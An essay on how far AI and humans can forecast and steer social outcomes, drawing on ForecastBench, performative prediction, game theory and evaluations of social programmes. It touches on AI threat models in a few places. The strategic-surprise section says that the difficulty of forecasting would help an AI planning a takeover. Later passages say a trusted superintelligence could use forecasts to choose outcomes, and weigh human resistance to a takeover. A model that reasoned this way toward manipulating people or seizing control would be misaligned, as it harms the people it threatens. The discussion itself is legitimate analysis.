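ForecastBench is the main public contest between AI systems and superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) presented an updated version and cited two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two years.

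Cowen was much closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. The figures for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 15%, so those entries may be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters, but the data don't establish this.

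The contest converts Brier scores into an index on which always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives the October figures as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning, all of which are closer to 50 than to 100.

Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table. This is less surprising than success on market questions, because a computer can look up thousands of past values and work out how often a price rises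 in a month. Market questions more often concern one-off events, for which there is no such series. In July Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on these as well.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later that month, disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound, and the institute had listed it among its own caveats. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. Comparing them depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which becomes less reliable as time passes. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams had consistently beaten individuals in earlier experiments.

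In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also objected that developers keep submitting new systems, and with enough entries one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Luck could explain a single system doing so, but it is a weaker explanation for several companies reaching the same level within a few months.

The concern that forecasters copy the market is harder to dismiss. On market questions, the contest shows every participant the market's recent price, which already combines many people's judgements. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's data, Dominus (2026) calculated that anyone who submitted this price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the index for market questions. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than that. None clearly did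 better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The organisers' test models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Much of the apparent skill on these questions therefore comes from the market price, which the superforecasters also saw.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, and in mid-October Harford said the new human forecasts were still being gathered. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same months, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the spring of 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common, on topics from elections to Tesla's deliveries. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*,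 reported the latest season's results on 1 December. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

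The bots made no visible progress for a year and then almost closed the gap. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten human professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that this progress would stop at about the human level. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that few real-world tasks resemble chess, in which machines far surpass humans. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error" because chance plays a large part in events, and that trained people are already close to the best accuracy possible. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple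 automated tools.

The prediction still held in December 2026, when the bots had matched a team of professionals but not overtaken it. The institute says its own ForecastBench results fit parity better than outperformance. The contests are an inexact test because they mix geopolitics with sport, finance and science. If anything, that mix probably makes the bots look better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July, judged that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better in everything else.

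The same post calls the prediction a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if it keeps improving, we should worry that other skills will follow. According to the post, a decisive answer should come within two years. However, the best human forecasters already use AI for their research, so a contest between AI and people with AI could stay close for a long time even while both improved.

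### Why parity does not show where the ceiling is

We should expect progress to stop at human level only if humans are already near the limit. AI Impacts compares three games. Nearly everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a machine that matches us can't improve further. In chess, computers matched the best human in 1997 and kept improving. In the chaotic part of a pinball table, neither humans nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead. So we can't tell whether a machine will surpass humans just from the fact that it has matched them.

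The scores have the same ambiguity. A forecaster who said 69% for each of a series of events that all happened would score about 69 on the ForecastBench index. That forecaster was far too cautious and could have scored 100. Another who said 89% each time and was right 89% of the time would score almost the same. If the available information supports nothing firmer than 89%, the second forecaster has no room to improve.

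de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives reasons to think that AI has further to go. De Neufville is a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on political questions, and who has since changed his mind. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems. In half an hour, he says, a model can do research that would take him a week, and Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Some of the remaining faults are mundane, such as web pages that the systems fail to open. Others, like overconfidence, are faults that humans share. A forecaster that still makes avoidable mistakes is not at its ceiling, though we can't tell from this how much it would gain by fixing them.

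Agreement between forecasters doesn't show how far social events can be predicted either. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. These forecasts may be as good as the evidence allows, or all three forecasters may have relied on the same articles and missed the same thing.

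The ceiling also depends on the question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons, whereas the effects of a housing policy may take decades to appear. Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to rents if a council introduces a subsidy, and not only whether rents will rise next year. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

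Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If cities tend to introduce subsidies when rents are already climbing, a forecaster can correctly predict that subsidies and rising rents go together without knowing whether one causes the other. We can't rerun a city to check, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This should show whether the systems can tell causation from correlation, at least in a world much simpler than ours.

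Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Alexander's example is from the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Parity on ordinary questions evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts of unprecedented events, such as an AI takeover.

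### Strategic surprise

The historical record also offers little guidance on surprise attacks. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not end them, partly because data can be missing. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles on the island, since it had never done anything similar before. Brenner says a system trained only on the past would be inclined to make the same mistake.

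Other failures occurred despite the evidence. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, although there were ample signs that it would. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the scenario too improbable. The riskier such an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky and therefore more attractive.

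These cases show different limits. More intelligence might have led the CIA's analysts to treat the lack of photographs as a reason for doubt, but it would not have given them the photographs. The Israeli general had the evidence, and a better forecast would have helped only if he believed it. An AI that made its own decisions would not have to convince a general, but Brenner expects it to have its own point of view and defend it, so it could be surprised too. That is plausible, but a superintelligence would not necessarily be surprised as often as we are.

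The argument also has a worrying implication that Brenner does not discuss. If surprise favours the attacker, the difficulty of forecasting helps an AI planning a takeover as well as the people it threatens. The AI would not need to foresee everything its opponents might do, as long as they failed to foresee the attack.

Brenner's deeper objection is that the future is not fixed, so even perfect data would leave several outcomes possible. He thinks politics will always be harder to forecast than the weather, because a government that learns what its rival expects can do something else, while acting on a weather forecast does not change the weather.

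## What happens when people react to the prediction or the policy?

A housing office that forecasts higher rents, or announces a subsidy to help tenants pay them, gives landlords a reason to act differently. Some reactions like this set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, but the economist Oskar Morgenstern was mostly wrong when he argued in 1928 that they make accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. If he had been right, greater intelligence would be of little use on reflexive problems.

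### Rules, targets and forecasts

People change their behaviour when the rules change, so a pattern that held under the old rules may disappear under the new ones. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), illustrated this with a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Two other economists had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms would expect any tax change to last. But governments also use the credit temporarily, to fight recessions, and a firm that expects it to end next year will hurry to buy machines it would otherwise have bought later. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit, and about 7 times in the most extreme case. These are rough figures from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a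 more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller ratio.

Lucas concluded that success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. The same caution applies to the AI systems that now match superforecasters.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and expect instead of extrapolating their past habits. This works best when a government announces a rule and people understand it, because the forecaster then knows what they expect. Policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", he wrote. He thought even "conceivable future models" could not predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies. That may be too strong, because a superintelligence could learn a good deal about people's expectations from what they say and buy. It would still have little evidence if the policy were so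 new that people had not yet formed expectations about it.

A measure can also lose its value once it becomes a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in British monetary policy in 1975. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts children's success at school partly from the number of books in their home. Parents who find out can raise their child's predicted success by buying more books, even if nobody reads them.

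The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation in the 1970s, now called Campbell's law, and added that the pressure to meet a target also corrupts the activity being measured. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, where schools paid contractors based on how much pupils improved on reading tests. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to some of the test questions. The scores became a worse measure of reading, and the pupils lost time they could have spent learning to read.

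A published forecast can change the event it predicts, even without a new rule or target. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation app correctly calculates that a small country road is faster and recommends it to everyone, so that road jams too.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The app wrongly forecast the traffic as if nobody would react to the forecast. Two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices and the other by Herbert Simon on elections, showed that a forecaster can often account for such reactions.

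Suppose a candidate would get 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when she seems certain to win. She loses a quarter of a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 58%, she gets 56% and the forecast is wrong. But if the pollster publishes 56.4%, she loses 1.6 points and gets exactly 56.4%. Mathematicians call this figure a fixed point, because the result matches the forecast when it is published.

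We can see why a fixed point must exist by imagining that the pollster tries every forecast from 0 to 100%. With a forecast of 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and with a forecast of 100%, it can't be higher. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal for at least one forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this reasoning to many quantities at once. Votes come in whole numbers, so the result does change in jumps, but in an electorate of millions they are too small to matter.

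Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private forecast, one that nobody else hears. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it, the forecaster must know how people will respond to every possible forecast, including how far they will believe it. Such a forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report that researchers disagree about how strongly polls push voters towards the leading party or the trailing one.

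*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) gives a theoretical exception. In markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 results refute the claim that reactions always defeat a public forecast, but they don't guarantee that a correct one exists in every case.

### Correcting a forecast again and again

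A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond might simply publish a forecast, see what happens and publish the result as the next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. Suppose that the price of a crop is

price = a + b × forecast

where a is the part of the price that does not depend on the forecast, and b is the change in the price when the forecast rises by one dollar. The fixed point is a/(1 − b).

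If buyers stock up when they expect a high price, b is positive. With a = 10 and b = 0.5, the fixed point is 20 dollars. If farmers respond to a high forecast by planting more, the price falls and b is negative. With b = −1.2 and a = 44, the fixed point is again 20 dollars. The table shows what happens when the forecaster publishes each year's price as the next year's forecast.

| Forecast in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
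|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0.5 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 17.50 | 18.75 | 19.38 |
| a = 44, b = −1.2 | 21.00 | 18.80 | 21.44 | 18.27 | 22.07 |

The error is multiplied by b each year. When b is 0.5, the error halves every year, but when b is −1.2, it changes sign and grows by a fifth every year, so forecasts that started only a dollar from 20 swing further and further away from it.

A slightly cleverer forecaster could easily avoid this problem. Two years of forecasts and prices are enough to work out that b is −1.2 and calculate the fixed point directly. Even without that calculation, the forecaster could get close to the fixed point by moving each forecast only halfway towards the latest price, which would give forecasts of 21, 19.9 and 20.01.

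It is much harder when b is close to 1. With a = 10, the fixed point is 500 if b is 0.98 and 1,000 if b is 0.99, so a tiny error about how people respond doubles the forecast. If b is exactly 1, the price always ends up ten dollars above the forecast and there is no fixed point at all. (The 1954 theorem does not apply here because this price has no upper bound.)

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that this kind of sensitivity can make every method fail. The proof uses two populations that respond to forecasts in almost the same way but have their fixed points near opposite ends of the scale. With limited data, no algorithm can make predictions that are both informative and reliable for both populations. In simulations with 5,000 or more observations, the algorithm tested gave the useless answer "0 or 1" more than 99.7% of the time. This is a worst case, since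 the proof makes the two populations more alike as the amount of data grows. But a more intelligent forecaster with the same data could not do better, because the data can't reliably distinguish the two populations.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning engineers face the same problem when a model affects the data they later use to train it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank whose model rates a customer as likely to default. So the bank charges the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on newer data, much as the crop forecaster publishes the latest price. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on data shaped by its own predictions produces the same model.

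They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that the engineers try to minimise. γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β is how much its slope can change when the data or the model changes. In the crop example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. Outside this range retraining can fail to settle, as it did with b = −1.2.

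The condition also rules out sudden jumps, which are common in practice. For example, some public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 70%, and a student has a 60% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it. No prediction can be correct, because any prediction below 70% gets the student help and raises the chance to 80%, while a prediction of 70% or more leaves it at 60%.

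*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can get round any such jump by randomising. The school's model could give half of these students a prediction just under 70% and the other half a prediction just over it. Half of them would get help, and 70% of the whole group would graduate, as predicted. The forecast would be right on average but useless for deciding whom to help. The school's aim is also for students to graduate, so it succeeds if a prediction of 60% leads to help and the student graduates, even if the forecast was inaccurate.

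Perdomo also shows that a self-consistent forecast can be the worst one available. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No single forecast matches the probability it produces. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average, but gets a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than blind guessing. One who says 0% gives the event a 1% chance and scores 0.01, as does one who says 100%. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy would do best to push events towards whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

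Palacio-Vera reaches a related result for situations such as bank runs, in which people do what they expect others to do. If depositors fully believe the forecaster, predicting a run can cause one that would not otherwise have happened. In such cases, people's reactions increase the forecaster's power, and a superintelligence that people trusted could use its forecasts to choose between outcomes.

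In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) widened the range of reactions that a learning system can handle. They studied algorithms whose average error eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and proved that switching at random between the models such an algorithm has produced gives a stable result, however people respond. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Even when one is guaranteed to exist, the problem can belong to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

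Another limit is how many times a system has to be tried on real people. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, developed a method that needs exponentially fewer trials than earlier ones, and proved that in the worst case hardly any further improvement is possible. For high accuracy, the number of trials has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters in the model. They note that a social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can change its model only a few dozen times a year. A city that revises its housing rules once a year would learn far more slowly.

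This limit applies to a learner that knows nothing in advance about how people respond. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, someone who knows the response well enough to simulate it can do all the trials on a computer. A superintelligence with a good model of human behaviour might need few real trials, but it would first have to acquire that model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. An employment office's model could then work well for its current clients and fail for everyone who came later.

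### Opponents who react on purpose

Drivers and voters don't usually set out to make a forecast wrong, but opponents do. A simple example is the game of matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show them at the same time. One player wins both pennies if they match, and the other wins them if they differ.

Suppose that one player is a superintelligence that has studied every move its human opponent ever made, and the human decides by tossing the coin. If the machine shows heads, it has a half chance of winning a penny and a half chance of losing one:

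½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

The sum is the same if it shows tails or mixes the two. Its expected gain is zero however intelligent it is, because there is nothing to predict. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a similar strategy exists in every two-player game where the number of strategies is finite and one side's gain is the other's loss. The strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

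The protection depends on the choice being truly random and staying secret. People who try to choose at random without a coin tend to alternate too often, and in the 1950s engineers at Bell Labs built simple machines that beat human players by detecting such patterns. Secrecy is easy with a penny, but an army that picks a landing beach by lot still has to load its ships and brief its officers, and an intelligent opponent could notice the preparations.

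The opponent must also have no other moves. In one variant of the game, the guesser can grab the penny, and then it doesn't matter how the other player chose. Real opponents can bribe a guard, form an alliance or attack something nobody thought to defend. A superintelligence would probably be better than we are at finding such moves.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guaranteed result may be bad. A guard who picks one of two doors at random will stop a thief half the time. With ten doors, the guard will stop the thief one time in ten. Choosing at random keeps the thief from predicting which door is guarded, but one guard can still cover only one door.

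In more complicated games, finding the safe strategy also takes intelligence. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of the game by approximating such a strategy. The professionals could in principle have held it to a draw on average, but they did not know how. Most real conflicts, including human resistance to an AI takeover, resemble matching pennies much less than poker does, so the matching pennies result offers little reassurance.

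### What a better model can absorb

A better model can account for reactions that are regular and can be learned beforehand. If landlords reliably take 40 cents of every dollar of rent subsidy, a city that wants each tenant to gain 100 dollars can work out that it must pay about 167 dollars. A superintelligence would presumably estimate the landlords' share more accurately than we can. But predicting the reaction doesn't prevent it, so the city still has to find the extra 67 dollars.

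Gaming a target is harder to account for, because people keep looking for new ways to do it. A more intelligent examiner could write questions that nobody has seen before and detect more cheating. People who gain from high scores would then have a reason to find subtler methods, perhaps using their own AI systems. The examiner's advantage would depend on how much more intelligent it was than the people and AI systems trying to fool it.

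The firmest limits arise when the necessary information doesn't exist yet or can't be obtained. Examples include an opponent's coin toss and a population whose response to a policy nobody can work out without trying it. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of trials, but tenants still can't respond to a subsidy before they hear about it.

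## How much do deliberate interventions change social outcomes?

Most of the social programmes that evaluators have tested since the 1960s had small effects or none, but a few interventions, such as vaccination, changed life for billions of people. Programmes can fall short for various reasons, such as landlords raising rents to capture part of a subsidy. Whether a superintelligence could do better depends on why most programmes have fallen short.

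### Rossi's iron law

The American sociologist Peter Rossi spent much of his career evaluating social programmes, and he wanted them to work. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, Rossi (1987) summarised two decades of results in the rule that the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero, where net impact means the change beyond what would have happened anyway. If 40% of people on a training course find work, and so do 40% of similar people who never took it, the course has no net impact.

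Rossi also proposed a "stainless steel law", that the better an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect. Motivated people tend to sign up for training, and many of them would have found jobs without it, so comparing them with people who didn't sign up can make the course look more effective than it is. Randomised trials avoid this bias by using chance to decide who gets the training. Rossi's "brass law" is that programmes designed to change individuals are especially likely to fail.

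Rossi meant these as exaggerated statements of a tendency, and he named exceptions, such as American old-age pensions and public health insurance, which had dramatically improved the lives of older people. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) called his earlier paper a source of considerable embarrassment. He had relied on his impression of the reports he had read, without counting anything, and he no longer thought anyone could take the law seriously as first stated. But he still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect.

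His account of why programmes fail has held up better than the law. Some designers misunderstand the problem, some choose the wrong remedy, and some have a sound plan that an agency carries out badly. In one experiment, researchers offered poor families a rent subsidy if they moved to better housing, but few moved because the cost of moving used up most of the gain. In California, prisoners were supposed to speak frankly in counselling groups led by prison guards. In Baltimore, researchers paid released prisoners a small allowance for three months and lowered re-arrests by 8 percent. When state employment agencies ran the scheme in Texas and Georgia, they paid only people who were out of work. Recipients stayed unemployed longer, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared.

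A planner without superintelligence could have avoided these mistakes by asking the families what moving would cost, or by thinking about why a prisoner might not confide in a guard. If most programmes fail for reasons like these, the returns to intelligence could be large, provided the agencies delivering them followed the better plans.

### Fifty years of trials in criminal justice

Megan Stevenson, an economist who studies criminal justice, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023). Stevenson started from a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh, who had looked for every randomised trial of the previous half century that was in English, had at least 100 participants and measured offending. They found 122, on subjects such as counselling, boot camps, job training and intensive probation. Only 29 (24%) found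 a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Including results that were not statistically significant, 77 trials (63%) found some benefit.

Researchers had rarely tried to repeat the successes. Stevenson follows several programmes that looked promising enough for someone to test them again:

| Programme | Early result | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting suspects after domestic violence calls (Minneapolis) | Substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months | One of six repeat trials found a significant benefit |
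| Project HOPE (Hawaii): short, certain jail terms for breaking probation | Large falls in drug use and time in jail | No detectable improvement across five sites |
| Multisystemic Therapy for young offenders and their families | Large falls in reoffending, in four trials run by its inventor | Close to zero across 15 trials, after allowing for unpublished failures |
| Becoming a Man (Chicago): teaching teenagers to pause before they react | 45–50% fewer arrests for violent crime | Close to zero in later groups |
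| Summer jobs for teenagers | Fewer arrests | Fewer arrests again, but little sign of better schooling or later earnings |

Rossi had counted the Minneapolis experiment among the exceptions to his iron law. By the time the repeat trials finished, states across the country had used the experiment to justify mandatory arrest laws.

The survey is good evidence that large effects are rare, but the 24% figure is only weak evidence that most programmes do nothing, because small trials miss small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in re-arrests from 50% to 45%, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group. For a fall from 50% to 49%, it needs about 39,000. Stevenson accepts that many of the trials were too small, and supposes for the sake of argument that each had a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect. If so, and if 2.5% of useless programmes passed by luck, we would expect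 29 successes when slightly more than half of the programmes had a real but modest effect. That share would be lower if some failures went unpublished.

Stevenson describes a social world full of "stabilizers", forces that push people back towards the path they were already on. She compares this to an orange in a bowl, which rolls back down after someone pushes it up the side and lets go. A training course may give a former prisoner a temporary job, but whatever made it hard to find work before is still there when the course ends. Reformers hope for a "cascade", in which the job leads to a home, the home to stability, and stability to a life without drugs or crime, but the trials suggest that cascades are rare.

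Stevenson says that these terms restate the evidence more abstractly without explaining it, so they are not a separate reason to think that a more intelligent planner would fail. Her explanation, given elsewhere in the article, is that people have already removed the barriers to a better life that they could easily remove. An outsider with a small programme can then add little, unless it provides something that people could not get for themselves.

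### The replies to Stevenson

The magazine Vital City asked about a dozen social scientists to respond, according to Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024). Most accepted that large, repeatable effects are scarce, but disagreed about why they are scarce or how much that matters.

In Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, the health economist Sherry Glied thinks that new ideas usually fail in every field. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics study in preclinical research reach the market. Social problems are also old. The Romans knew that street lighting might reduce crime, and Glied would find it worrying if reformers had missed a powerful remedy for centuries. She thinks we are probably close to the "feasible margin", so even a good programme will have a modest effect.

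Glied thinks there is little room for improvement. But she also says that drug trials have better prospects than social programmes because they generally build on new science, while social programmes mostly use old technology. A superintelligence that produced new science could change how much social programmes can achieve, and we could infer little about the new limit from centuries of human experience.

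The criminologist Aaron Chalfin, in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, objects to the standard Stevenson sets, because improvements of 5 or 10% are worth having and can compound. If ten measures each cut violence by 5% and don't interfere with one another, together they cut it by about 40%. Chalfin also notes that New York had more than 2,000 murders in 1990 and fewer than 300 in 2018. Chicago began with a similar murder rate and had returned to near its peak when Chalfin wrote. So a social outcome can change by more than 80% within a generation, though researchers can't say how much of New York's fall was due to policy.

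Vital City's *It's Hard to Change People* distinguishes measures that try to change what people want, such as counselling and boot camps, from those that change what people can do or the consequences of doing it. This distinction, which Rossi anticipated in his brass law, explains much of Stevenson's list, because changing what people want is very hard. Extra patrols on the most dangerous streets make crime riskier there and reduce it by a small but fairly consistent amount. On this view, summer jobs work mainly by keeping teenagers busy.

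Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* argues that Stevenson relies too heavily on a 2006 survey and overlooks newer successes, such as a supportive housing programme in Denver that reduced arrests. It adds that failed trials are also useful, because governments can gain a good deal by stopping harmful programmes. Scared Straight, which took young people into adult prisons to frighten them away from crime, increased offending, and the evidence helped to end it in many places.

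### Nudges in journals and in government

Selective publication can make a field look more successful than it is. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as through a simpler form or a reminder letter, while forbidding nothing and hardly altering financial incentives. Published trials of nudges looked impressive, and by 2017 governments had set up about 200 units to use nudges. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared the published trials with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest American units. These units had kept records of every trial, including failures.

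Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the trials published in academic journals, and by 1.4 points in the trials run by the government units. The economists attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication in the journals, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

The paper's draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), shows how this happened. The typical academic nudge reached 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 6 points. If a nudge really adds 1 or 2 points, a small trial will usually find nothing, and researchers will often leave it unpublished. If luck makes the effect look like 8 points, they publish it. The typical government nudge reached about 10,000 people, so its result depended much less on luck.

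The draft also reports people's guesses of the average effect in the government trials, made before they saw the result. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times too high, but people who designed nudges for a living guessed 1.95. An AI that learned about nudges from journals could easily make the same mistake as the other forecasters, although a careful one could correct for the failed trials missing from journals, as the two economists did.

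*Scaling Nudges* (2025) reports that concern about whether nudges can produce meaningful change has since grown. But an increase of 1.4 percentage points is a good result for a letter. For every million letters a city sends, about 14,000 more people respond, at almost no cost. That increase is still far too small to solve the problem the letter is about.

### Moving to Opportunity

Some programmes instead look like failures until someone checks again much later. In the 1990s the American housing department ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity with about 4,600 poor families in five cities. A lottery gave some families a voucher they could use only in a neighbourhood where fewer than 10% of people were poor. Others got an ordinary rent voucher or none.

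In follow-ups over the next decade and a half, the adults who moved were healthier and felt safer, but earned no more than those who stayed. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz used tax records to trace the children. Those who had moved to a low-poverty neighbourhood before they were 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had no voucher, and more of them went to college. Children who were older when they moved gained nothing, and may have lost slightly.

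Stevenson includes this among the rare lasting successes, but adds that moving did not reduce arrests. She also doubts that a government could simply expand it, because if enough poor families moved to a rich neighbourhood, the neighbourhood would change, and so might the effect of living there.

An evaluator who judged the experiment by earnings after ten years would have called it a failure. Even the most intelligent evaluator would have had to wait for the children to grow up to measure their adult earnings. But a better analyst might have guessed that young children would gain most, and looked for early signs of it.

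### Smallpox, vaccines and cash

In 1967, when smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. Ten years later, a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch it naturally. The campaign cost about 300 million dollars, much less than many social programmes that had no measurable effect.

The smallpox vaccinators had several advantages that a city fighting poverty lacks. Their freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and health workers could quickly learn to give it with a simple forked needle. One dose protected a person for years. The virus lived only in humans and usually caused an unmistakable rash, so teams could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. They could also tell when they had finished, because the cases stopped.

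Other vaccines have also been successful. In 2024 Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated that routine immunisation had saved 154 million lives in 50 years. But a good vaccine does not guarantee success. Polio was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, 37 years after governments resolved to eradicate it, partly because some parents refused the vaccine and militants murdered vaccinators.

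Cash transfers have also improved social outcomes. In Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO*, the economists Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig describe Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers whose children went to school and had medical check-ups. A randomised trial in the late 1990s found that it improved schooling, health care and nutrition. Mexico expanded it nationwide, and more than 50 countries copied it. A version in New York did less well, perhaps because most children there already went to school and saw a doctor.

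Two results from 2025 show how much the setting matters. In rural Kenya, a team including the economist Edward Miguel studied a charity's one-off gifts of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households. Infant deaths fell by almost half, mostly because women could afford to give birth in hospital and rest around the birth, though the effect faded after the payments ended. In the United States, the Baby's First Years trial gave some poor mothers $333 a month and others $20. By age four, the children whose mothers got more did no better on language, behaviour or the other main measures of development. Money saved lives in Kenya because mothers already wanted to reach a hospital and lacked the fare and fees, but it is much less clear what an American mother could have bought to speed up her child's development.

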